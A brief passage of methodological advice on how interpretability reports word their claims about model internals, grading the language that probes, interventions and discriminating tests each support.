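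If the only evidence is a probe that passes the usual controls, the report should say that the activity "carries information about" the variable. If an intervention also changes the output in the predicted way, the report can say that the model "uses" that information under the tested conditions. The report should say that the feature is about the situation or the world only if it names a case where that reading and the text-based one make different predictions, and gives the result.
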